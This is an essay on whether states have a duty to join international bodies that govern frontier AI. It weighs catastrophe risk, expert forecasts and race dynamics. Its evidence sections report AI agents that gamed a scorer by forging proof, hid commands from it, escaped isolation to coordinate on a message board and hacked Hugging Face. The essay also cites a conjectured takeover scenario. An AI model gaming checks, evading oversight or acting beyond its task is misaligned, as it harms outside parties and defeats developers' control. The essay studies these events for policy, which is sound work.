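# Whether states have a duty to join international bodies that govern frontier AI development

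## What would states be joining, and what would a duty to join require?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of developing them. A general-purpose model is one that users can apply to many tasks, such as writing software or planning a laboratory experiment, without training a new model for each. In Lawfare, a US outlet on law and security, some of the people who introduced the term recall that their white paper of July 2023 reserved "frontier" for highly capable models that could also severely threaten public safety, for instance by helping someone acquire weapons of mass destruction or by evading human control. The broader definition above, which doesn't require a model to be dangerous, suits questions about treaties better, because part of an international body's job would be to find out whether a given model is dangerous.

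Companies build most frontier AI, chiefly in the United States and China, which are therefore the main frontier states. Its effects reach other countries. New York University's Center on International Cooperation, in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), describes two cases involving AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers. In July 2026 a swarm of agents built by the US company OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. That month 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier.

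Many governments now want an international body for frontier AI, meaning a standing organisation that states set up and run together. Whether a state owes it to others to join is a question of political philosophy as much as international law. The answer depends on the kind of body, which could be anything from a panel of scientists to an authority that orders laboratories to stop work.

### What an international body could do

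The least demanding function is to assess the science. Experts gather what researchers know about the abilities and risks of current models and publish it, roughly as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. A member state nominates experts, pays a modest share of the costs and keeps full control of its own policy.

Setting standards goes a little further. A standard might specify how to test whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, and what result should cause alarm. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the UN Security Council in September 2026 for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Standards have little force until national regulators adopt them as rules, so a state can belong to a standard-setting body and ignore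 most of its standards.

Collecting incident reports requires more of a member. Its government has to make companies disclose their failures, and then has to pass on information that is embarrassing and sometimes useful to an attacker. Governments also need to agree on what counts as an incident. Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked the Council for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism. How much companies would have to hand over is undecided. Altman wanted rapid reporting and secure channels between governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, went further and suggested mandatory sharing of full agent traces, which are complete records of what an agent did.

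A body with only these functions depends on what its members choose to tell it, unless it can also inspect them directly. Verification means checking, by inspection or technical means, that states and developers keep to agreed limits. For frontier AI this could involve visits to data centres, records of how companies use their chips, or tests that outside evaluators run on unreleased models. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked the Council for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier capabilities and check that others keep their commitments. The drawback for members is that inspectors who can confirm that a company is not training a forbidden model will probably also learn a good deal about its permitted ones.

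Under licensing, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. At the same meeting, Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI, as the journalist Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. National authorities could issue the licenses, much as they certify aircraft under standards that states agree on through the International Civil Aviation Organization. An international body could then audit the national licensers. A state that would never accept a foreign licensing office might accept this arrangement.

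The most drastic function is to halt development, either a single training run or all work above some level of capability. A frontier state that accepted this would let outsiders stop work in an industry that its economy and perhaps its armed forces rely on. The power to halt is also of little use without inspection, because nobody could otherwise tell whether a developer had obeyed.

### What existed by December 2026

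No worldwide body yet inspects, licenses or halts frontier AI. The United Nations' arrangements are much milder. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise evidence without prescribing policy. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a recurring meeting at which governments and others compare their approaches. The panel has been willing to discuss particular companies. Its account of the Hugging Face attack, published just as the General Assembly opened in September 2026, described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Both the panel and the Dialogue serve the whole UN membership, so states have nothing to join. They can only supply or withhold experts, information and delegates.

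The Security Council also matters because its decisions can bind every UN member. The United Kingdom held the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States convened a second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The Center on International Cooperation notes that the meeting France convened on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control. France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for international peace and security because it makes dangerous expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

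The Council meeting was a briefing, a format for hearing speakers. The company heads who spoke asked governments to restrain their own industry. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband replied that the task "cannot be left to them" and promised to pursue a single set of global standards when the United Kingdom leads the G20 in 2027 (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). The United States rejected any new global governance structure, while China defended each country's freedom to choose its own AI technology. Both have a veto in the Council, so it can impose rules on frontier developers only if neither government blocks them.

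Two days earlier, the Norwegian prime minister, the Finnish president and other leaders had published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the most direct request so far for a new institution. The text is on the Finnish president's website. It asks companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and it asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would be "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

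A capability threshold is a level of ability that states agree on in advance, such as the point at which a model can carry out AI research without human help. Under the Call, states would meet if a developer crossed such a threshold. The Call doesn't specify what they would do at the meeting, and it mentions neither international licences nor a power to halt development. The institution it proposes would therefore go no further than verification, and the Call asks states only to explore verification, which commits them to little.

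The page of 21 September lists leaders of twenty states, including Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Türkiye, and the President of the European Commission. Four days later the count was 26 countries, not including the United States or China, according to *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) in the Turkish-language Perspektif. By 2 November it was about 30, according to *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026) on the Slovak news site Teraz.sk.

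The Norwegian professor Morten Goodwin told the broadcaster NRK that the Call has no real power, as Eriksen (2026) reported in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*. Goodwin is right, but the Call is a request to build an institution and could hardly have that institution's powers. His criticism will look stronger if a year passes and nobody has drafted anything.

The Paris Call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November and, unlike the September Call, has companies among its signatories. The version on Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. An earlier list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has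 only six of those states, but the declaration was still open to endorsement then.

The signatories commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publishing the non-sensitive findings in a standard format, sharing information about serious incidents, and providing early warning. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training, but each company keeps control of its own mechanism. Signatories also promise strict compliance with the safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. The wording on international arrangements is more cautious, and governments see value in exploring whether "a cooperation mechanism would help". They also seem to have bargained over verification, which is listed among the urgent priorities in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) but is missing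 from the same sentence in the Canadian version.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call lacks teeth. This seems fair, since the declaration has no enforcement provisions. But nine governments signed its statement that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone, and they wrote of a "collective responsibility" to protect citizens. This moral language comes close to the idea of a shared duty. It does not establish that any particular state must join anything, because the members of a group can meet a collective responsibility in quite different ways.

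Several narrower arrangements exist alongside these texts. The United States and China have a limited deal on AI incidents, and China has founded an intergovernmental World AI Cooperation Organization. The G7 group of rich democracies has a reporting framework for AI developers, the Hiroshima AI Process. G7 leaders left it out of their summit texts after it was updated in May 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. In late November the UN Secretary-General urged states to put AI safeguards in place within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

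### Moral duties, legal duties and consent

The September Call and the Paris Call are political declarations, not treaties. A government that signs one can expect others to remind it of what it signed, but it takes on no legal duty, meaning a duty that a treaty or another source of law imposes. A moral duty does not depend on law. A state that has signed no AI treaty might have no legal duty to warn its neighbours about a dangerous model, but it could still do serious wrong by keeping quiet.

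Most of the moral duties that philosophers discuss in this area are pro tanto duties, which count in favour of an act but can be outweighed by other reasons. Suppose a country at war has a duty to let inspectors into its data centres, some of which also run its air defences. The danger of exposing those defences might justify keeping the inspectors out for a time, but the government would still have to explain its refusal, offer some other form of assurance and let the inspectors in once the danger had passed. States can therefore have a pro tanto duty to join an international body even if some of them are justified, all things considered, in staying out, so finding one state with a good excuse does not refute the claim that the duty exists.

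A duty to join also raises the question of who owes it. States sign treaties and send delegates, but a state acts for a people, a political community regarded as having a right to govern itself. A government may refuse to join a body that most of its citizens want to join, or bind them for decades to one they would have rejected. The people bear the consequences in either case, which is why objections to international authority usually appeal to the rights of peoples rather than the convenience of governments.

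International law starts from state consent, the principle that a state is bound only by the international rules it has accepted, with exceptions such as the prohibition of genocide. This principle leaves states legally free to decide whether to join an international body, but it doesn't settle whether refusing would be morally wrong. A moral duty to join is therefore compatible with state consent, just as a parent whose child needs an operation may have a moral duty to sign the consent form, even though the surgeon has no right to operate until the parent signs.

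### Five things a duty might require

"States have a duty to take part" could mean any of the following.

1. A state must negotiate. It sends delegates who have authority to agree to something, responds seriously to what others propose and does not stall.
2. It must help to create a body, which takes more than turning up: drafting, offering money and expertise, giving ground on some points, and bringing reluctant governments along.
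3. It must join the body once it exists, normally by ratifying a treaty.
4. It must obey the body's rules. This usually means changing domestic law and making companies comply, including with decisions that the state voted against.
5. It must fund and sustain the body, and stay when membership becomes inconvenient.

Participating in an international body means joining it, supplying what it needs, complying with its rules and helping to keep it going. Negotiating and creating the body come earlier, and a state can have a duty to do those things without having a duty to participate in whatever body results.

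Suppose talks begin and Kenya, whose president signed the September Call, has a duty to negotiate because its people share the danger, attending requires little of it, and a body designed without African governments would probably serve them badly. Suppose the talks then produce a licensing authority in which only the frontier states vote. Those states exempt their own military projects, and the rules forbid every other member to train a model above a certain size. Kenya argued against these terms in good faith and lost. It is hard to see why it should now obey the rules, since it did what the duty to negotiate required and the rules would put the whole burden of restraint on countries that had no vote.

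A duty to negotiate constrains a state even if the state doesn't have to accept every result, because negotiating in good faith rules out some reasons for refusing. Had the talks produced fair terms, Kenya could not in good faith have rejected them merely because it hoped to enjoy the safety that other countries' restraint would bring. How far the duty to negotiate leads to the other duties therefore depends on the quality of the proposed terms.

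A state can also meet one of the later duties without meeting the others. The United States has never ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but it follows most of the convention's navigation rules as binding custom. Many states join organisations and then fail to pay their contributions. Under the UN Charter, a member that falls two full years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly but remains a member.

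How strong the argument for a duty to join must be depends on what the body does and how the state would participate. Joining a body that only assesses science requires a delegate and a small fee, and almost any reason for concern about AI would support it. Obeying a body that can halt a training run needs a much stronger argument for a frontier state, which would have to give up a possible lead over its rivals if foreign officials ordered it to stop. Advocates can describe both as a duty to join, but an argument for the first falls far short of justifying the second.

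## Does the risk of catastrophe from AI oblige states to act?

The most obvious reason for a state to join an international body that governs frontier AI is the danger of the technology. A moral argument based on that danger goes as follows.

1. Frontier development on a state's territory exposes people everywhere to a risk of grave harm.
2. Most of those people have not accepted the risk.
3. Those who impose such a risk, or permit it when they could prevent it, must reduce it to a level that they can justify to the people who bear it.
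4. A state that hosts frontier development must therefore reduce the risk from it to such a level.

The claim about consent is the easiest to defend. A farmer in Malawi has no say in American or Chinese politics and may never have used a chatbot, but a pathogen designed with AI could still kill her. Lack of consent alone doesn't make a risk wrong, though. Every driver endangers pedestrians without asking them, and a rule against all such risks would forbid most of ordinary life. Driving is tolerable because pedestrians also benefit from roads, drivers have to pass a test and maintain their brakes, and insurers compensate most victims. Frontier AI does worse on each count. Its benefits reach poor countries unevenly, companies choose many of their own precautions, and nobody could compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe. Some risk is justifiable, but only after developers and governments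 have taken every precaution whose burden is reasonable given the harm it prevents.

A government can share responsibility for the risks AI models impose on other countries, even though private companies train them. Suppose a private firm builds a nuclear reactor without a containment shell a few kilometres from the border, and the government connects it to the grid and never inspects it. The neighbours would rightly blame the government as well as the firm. Frontier states have similar control over AI companies, whose offices and data centres are largely in those states and subject to their laws.

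### Protecting one's own citizens

Even a government that thinks it owes foreigners very little owes its own citizens protection in return for the taxes and obedience it demands from them. This idea is at least as old as Thomas Hobbes, who held in 1651 that subjects must obey a sovereign only as long as it can protect them. An AI catastrophe that began in California would kill Californians too, so the US government has reason to prevent it even if it cares only about Americans.

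This version also applies to states that develop no frontier AI. Norway imposes hardly any of the risk, but it owes Norwegians protection from it. Norwegian officials have no power to inspect an American laboratory, but they can secure Norway's own networks and press other governments to act.

The argument from a state's duty to protect its citizens has two weaknesses. It gives a government no reason to worry about dangers that fall only on foreigners, such as a hacking tool that works against badly defended hospitals abroad. A government whose country is developing frontier AI could also use the argument against joining, by claiming that its citizens would be in more danger if a rival got ahead. Whether that claim is right depends on how the race between developers works.

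### Evidence that the risk is real

Both arguments depend on the risk being real. The best-documented warning is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what its authors learned in six days at OpenAI, where they worked for the evaluator METR with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test in which each had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and bring back a piece of data as proof, but some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents soon found a way to forge the proof, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject it. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another shared ideas on a message board, and roughly 700 of them went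 on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

The incident shows that current agents can cooperate in large numbers against their developer's intentions and harm an outside company in the process. It is much weaker evidence of a risk of catastrophe. Nobody died, and the agents were working towards a passing score. About 7% of the transcripts contained disguised commands, but these were small tests, and the disguises served to fool the scorer rather than people. The scope that the investigators agreed with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

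Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *the hugging face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She imagines agents setting up a hidden operation inside an AI company, drawing in newer models and weakening the systems that should detect them, while the company hands over more and more of its work. She expects agents to be capable of the hidden operation within about six months. The beginning of this scenario resembles what happened in July, but the rest is conjecture, and people would have to miss or ignore what was going on at each stage. One reader reasonably asked why OpenAI had not simply cut the test machines off from the internet. If ordinary care of this kind would have prevented the attack, governments have a reason to require it.

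In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) supplied a different kind of evidence, about what models can do when told to attack. It had built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. A model had first beaten the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11.

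The conditions favoured the attacker. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, that no human defenders were on duty, and that the network was small and had no cloud services. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. The results therefore don't show that a model would attack anyone unprompted, or that the public version would help a criminal. They matter if someone steals such a model or removes its safeguards, because a serious break-in would then cost less than a plane ticket. Even so, taking control of one company's computers falls far short of causing mass death.

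### What experts think the chances are

No AI incident has come close to killing millions of people, so any probability of that has to come from judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports how likely a panel of AI experts, surveyed in May and June 2026, thought it was that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1% and 10%. For a smaller disaster, in which an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median was 62%, with faults in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks as the most likely causes.

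In an older and better-known survey from 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that researchers saw four different wordings, and that the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. This answers the complaint about wording fairly well, but it doesn't show that the researchers have a reliable way to estimate the risk.

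Individuals disagree even more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Field also found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. This may explain some of the low estimates, though people who study AI safety often took it up because they were already worried. Experts also disagree about which harm to fear most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked experts for their three greatest concerns up to 2030, and only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer.

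Many of these numbers also depend on what governments do. Klainerman (2026) reports in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel doubted that a catastrophe would reach the 10% threshold because they expected earlier disasters to lead to protective rules. A government can't use such a forecast to justify doing nothing, since the forecast is low partly because it assumes that governments will act.

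### What a small probability amounts to

The expected deaths from an outcome are its probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill. This figure is a way to compare risks, not a prediction of the death toll, because in the cases below either everyone dies or nobody does. The table assumes a world population of 8 billion.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths worldwide | In the United States (340 million people) | In Norway (5.6 million people) |
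|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 3.4 million | 56,000 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 34,000 | 560 |

Even the lower American figure is close to the annual number of US road deaths, and no American government would treat road safety as optional. The argument from citizens therefore still holds if the estimate is cut a hundredfold.

A government should compare the cost of a precaution with how much it lowers the risk. A testing rule that cut a 1% risk to 0.9% would save 8 million lives in expectation. A rule that companies could easily evade might save none, however large the danger.

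### Disputed probabilities

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) rightly says that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI causing human extinction. Even so, a government would have to be extremely confident that the sceptics are right to ignore the risk altogether. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 90% chance that the sceptics are right and the risk of extinction is zero, and a 10% chance that the risk is 5%. The minister's overall estimate should then be 0.5%, which is 40 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people.

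Asking AI models won't settle the matter. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, and their answers clustered around 10%. Kauk concludes that these answers probably reflected what people had written, including the published surveys.

Some sceptics worry less about the numbers than about how fear affects policy. Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that science-fiction imagery and talk of AI as if it were human should not drive decisions, according to Xinhua. He also thought the greatest danger was an imbalance of AI power between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He has a point, since a frightened government might hand control of AI to a few trusted companies and worsen that imbalance. This affects how states should reduce the risk but doesn't excuse them from reducing it, and Delangue himself wants stronger global standards for disclosing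 incidents.

Uncertainty about a risk also creates a duty to investigate it. If nobody knows whether a model can help make a pathogen, and a test would show this at modest cost, the developer should run the test before release and the government should make sure that it does. The precautionary principle in law rests on similar reasoning.

### Lives lost by delay

Precautions can also cause deaths. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Council about a newly discovered molecular machine that might prove useful in gene therapy. If AI speeds up medicine, slowing AI down will mean that patients die who would otherwise have recovered.

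No one knows how many lives a delay would lose, but an invented figure can illustrate the comparison. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI would prevent 5% of those deaths, each year of delay would lose 3 million lives. To save more lives than it loses in expectation, a one-year delay would have to lower the chance that AI kills 8 billion people by more than about 0.04 percentage points (3 million divided by 8 billion). If that chance is 1%, the delay only has to remove about a twenty-fifth of it. If it is 0.01%, any one-year delay would lose more lives than it saves, because even removing the whole risk would save only 800,000 lives in expectation.

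The case for a long halt depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe, and someone who thinks the risk is very low can reasonably oppose one. The probability matters much less for testing models, protecting them from theft and reporting incidents, which take little time. A halt to frontier training would also leave existing models in use, including those that already help medical researchers, so the delay may do less harm than it first seems.

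When a government slows AI by forbidding a company to develop a cure, it stops a rescuer, which is worse than failing to rescue. The patients' deaths should therefore count in full. I would not put much weight on the objection that the government merely fails to help these patients, whereas permitting a catastrophe would mean sharing in killing people, which is worse.

The companies can't settle by themselves whether the benefits of AI justify the risk, though. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10–25% and have kept building AI. They may sincerely believe that the benefits are worth it, but they also stand to profit, and the farmer in Malawi has had no chance to disagree.

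### Tiny probabilities and future people

Multiplying probabilities by stakes can lead to absurd results. Suppose a stranger offers to save a trillion lives in exchange for your wallet. You are nearly certain the stranger is lying, but a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion lives is worth 1,000 lives in expectation, so it seems you should hand over the wallet. Most people take this as a sign that very small probabilities shouldn't dominate a decision, however large the stakes.

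Most estimates of the risk of catastrophe from AI are not extremely small. The Netherlands built some of its sea defences to withstand a storm expected once in 10,000 years, and few people think that was unreasonable. Also, if only the 8 billion people now alive count, extremely small risks would not justify much, since a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all of them amounts to eight expected deaths.

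That limit disappears once we count everyone who might live in the future. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) discuss longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. They cite an estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> future people if humanity stays on Earth, or roughly 10,000 for every person alive today. On that estimate, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100,000 lives, and almost any sacrifice by the living could seem worthwhile if it made extinction slightly less likely.

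There are good reasons not to rest a state's duty on this calculation. Some philosophers hold that it is no loss if possible people never exist. Others doubt that surviving this century would gain humanity much time, because later centuries may be just as dangerous. Schmidt and Barrett acknowledge both difficulties. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, add that few people share the moral outlook behind such calculations, and warn that the calculations could lead to responses that do more harm than good. They propose studying the risk of extinction separately from the question of what makes extinction bad. That separation seems right for governments, which have to justify their policies to citizens with very different moral views.

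The count of people at risk should, however, include those not yet born. If a catastrophe happens in 2090, many of its victims will have been born after 2026. Someone who buries a bomb with a hundred-year timer under a school wrongs the children it kills, even though none of them was alive at the time. The argument from imposed risk relies only on the ordinary belief that it is wrong to endanger people without good reason, whenever they live, so one can accept it without believing that we have a duty to bring trillions of people into existence.

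A state that hosts frontier AI development therefore has a pro tanto duty to reduce the risk of catastrophe, even on fairly sceptical estimates of that risk, and other states have a duty to protect their citizens from it as far as they can. How much they must give up depends on how likely a catastrophe is and on what each precaution achieves. The argument so far does not require states to join an international body. A frontier state could try to reduce the risk with its own inspectors, courts and powers to shut down a model, and it would have met its duty if these brought the risk down to a justifiable level.

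## Why might it not be enough for each state to act alone?

A frontier state can regulate the companies on its own territory but not those of its rivals. If the US government made every American developer slow down, Americans would still face whatever risk Chinese development created, and the United States might lose its lead as well. The Chinese government could say the same about American development. This may be a collective action problem, in which each party, by acting in its own interest, helps produce a result that is worse for all. Whether it is one depends on how much each state stands to gain or lose, as a simple game with invented numbers shows.

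### A race between two states

Suppose two frontier states must each choose between racing and pacing, which means slowing development enough for safety work to keep up. The chance of a catastrophe is 2% if both pace, 6% if one races and 10% if both race. Each state would lose 1,000 units in a catastrophe, so its expected loss from catastrophe is 20, 60 or 100 units. A state that races alone also gains 60 units from its lead, and the other loses 60 by falling behind, but neither gets ahead if both race.

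Each state ends at −20 if both pace and at −100 if both race. If only one races, its gain of 60 cancels its expected loss of 60, so it ends at 0, while its rival ends at −120.

A state does 20 units better by racing, whatever the other state does. If the other paces, racing gives 0 and pacing gives −20. If the other races, racing gives −100 and pacing gives −120. Two governments that follow their own interests will therefore both race and end at −100, although they could both have had −20 by pacing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when both governments understand the danger.

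The outcome changes if a lead is worth less or falling behind does less harm. The table shows what one state gets from each combination of choices.

| Lone racer's gain | Rival's loss | Both pace | Race alone | Pace alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | −20 | 0 | −120 | −100 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 30 | 60 | −20 | −30 | −120 | −100 | Pace if the other will, otherwise race |
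| 30 | 30 | −20 | −30 | −90 | −100 | Pace, whatever the other does |

If the gain is 30 and the loss is 60, a state that trusts its rival to pace will pace too, since −20 is better than −30. A state that expects its rival to race will race, since −100 is better than −120. This is an assurance game, and a state does better to pace if it thinks the chance that its rival will pace is more than two-thirds. If both figures are 30, trust doesn't matter, because pacing is better whatever the other state does.

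All three results depend on the 40 units a state loses when it races, because racing adds four percentage points to the risk. A state is therefore better off racing against a rival that paces only if the lead is worth more than 40 units, and against a rival that races only if falling behind would mean a loss of more than 40. If both governments thought every risk in the example was twice as high, each would expect to lose 80 units from the added risk of racing, and they would pace in all three cases. A body that only assesses the science could therefore change what states do if it found the danger greater than they had assumed and they believed the finding.

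### What a body would have to do

In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to pace does little because each state does better by breaking it. A penalty for racing would solve the problem if it were certain and reduced the racer's payoff by more than 20 units. If inspectors caught only half of violators, the penalty would have to exceed 40 units. States in this position need verification and some way to penalize violations.

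Rivals sometimes keep agreements that no one enforces, because they expect to deal with each other again and a state that cheats this year loses the other's cooperation next year. This incentive is weaker if a lead of a few months could decide the race permanently, which is a real possibility once AI does much of the work of building better AI.

In the assurance game, inspection or reliable reporting would be enough on its own, because a state that can see its rival pacing has no wish to race. If pacing is each state's best choice whatever the other does, states don't need an international body to restrain them, though they might still want one to share test results and warnings.

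Nobody knows which set of payoffs is most accurate, but American officials talk as if falling behind would be very damaging. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. If these statements are sincere, the United States does not see itself in the game where pacing is always best. But they don't show whether it would keep racing if it were sure that China had slowed down, which determines whether inspection would be enough or would need to be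 backed by penalties.

The game assumes that governments care only about their own losses. A more conscientious government might pace anyway, because it has a duty not to impose grave risks on foreigners. But if its rival kept racing, the risk would fall only from 10% to 6%. Reducing it to 2% requires the rival to pace too, so the government's duty to protect its citizens gives it a reason to seek an agreement. If the rival refuses, the government's obligations are harder to determine and depend partly on how much it would lose by pacing alone.

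### States that bear the risk and have no move

Most states have no frontier developers to slow down. In the game, a third state that would also lose 1,000 units in a catastrophe has an expected loss of 20, 60 or 100 units, depending on what the other two decide. Nighat Dad, who has served on the UN's scientific panel on AI, makes the same point in Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026). Dad says that a few companies and the governments that host them hold the brakes, but that the UN can at least keep everyone else from being merely the racetrack. Taiwan and the Netherlands are partial exceptions, because frontier developers depend on Taiwanese chips and Dutch chipmaking machines. Those two could slow the race if they were willing to bear the consequences.

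The frontier states might also agree with each other at everyone else's expense. Suppose racing speeds up economic growth so much that each of them gains 90 units when both race. Each would then end at −10, which it prefers to the −20 it gets by pacing. The two would have no collective action problem to solve and would willingly race, but the third state would still be at −100. It would complain that they had imposed a risk on it for their own benefit.

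In *The case for global governance of AI*, the philosopher Coeckelbergh (2024) gives an argument that covers such states. He says that as AI becomes more powerful, we have a moral responsibility to ensure that it benefits humanity as a whole and to deal with the problems it causes, including bias, lost jobs and military uses as well as safety. In his view, national regulation can't fully meet this responsibility because AI's effects cross borders, so it requires global cooperation and governance.

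Coeckelbergh thinks the argument works without a Hobbesian premise. Hobbes thought that individuals without a common authority would make one another's lives miserable, and some people would add that states without one might similarly race to the bottom on safety and ethics. The European Union, the United States and China had all begun to regulate AI by the time Coeckelbergh wrote, so things might not be as bleak as Hobbes would predict. But he thinks justice, equality and inclusion require a global framework even if there is no race, because "islands of regulation" do nothing for people who live elsewhere. His argument also doesn't rely on AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. He was sceptical about such AI in 2024, and he worried that talk of it gave more power to people like Altman, who in his view create the problem and also claim to sell the solution.

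Coeckelbergh is right that outsiders can have a complaint even if nobody is racing, as the example of joint racing shows. But his point about islands fits some harms much better than others. A European law against biased hiring software protects job applicants in Europe but not in Malawi. For a catastrophe that starts in a laboratory, it matters more where the laboratory is than where the victims are. Strict American rules on American developers would protect Malawians about as well as Americans, while strict Malawian rules would protect hardly anyone. If every frontier state regulated its developers well, most of the risk of catastrophe would be under control without a global framework, although Malawi would still have no say in what counted as well enough.

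He also answers the objection that a global framework is unrealistic. If this means that states won't cooperate, he points to the international rules for aviation and nuclear technology. If it means that states shouldn't hand over such powers, he repeats that something must be done about the risks. The second reply won't persuade someone who agrees but thinks national governments should be the ones to act.

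### What developers say about slowing down alone

Some people who build frontier AI say that competition stops them from slowing down. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warned that AI's capabilities might soon grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. The Decoder points out that they wanted the ability to slow development but did not call for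 a pause, and that they disagree among themselves about much else.

Amodei, who signed the statement, made a fuller case in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe if it had been more capable. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Governments would help, because the law makes some of this coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk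 if researchers used the time well.

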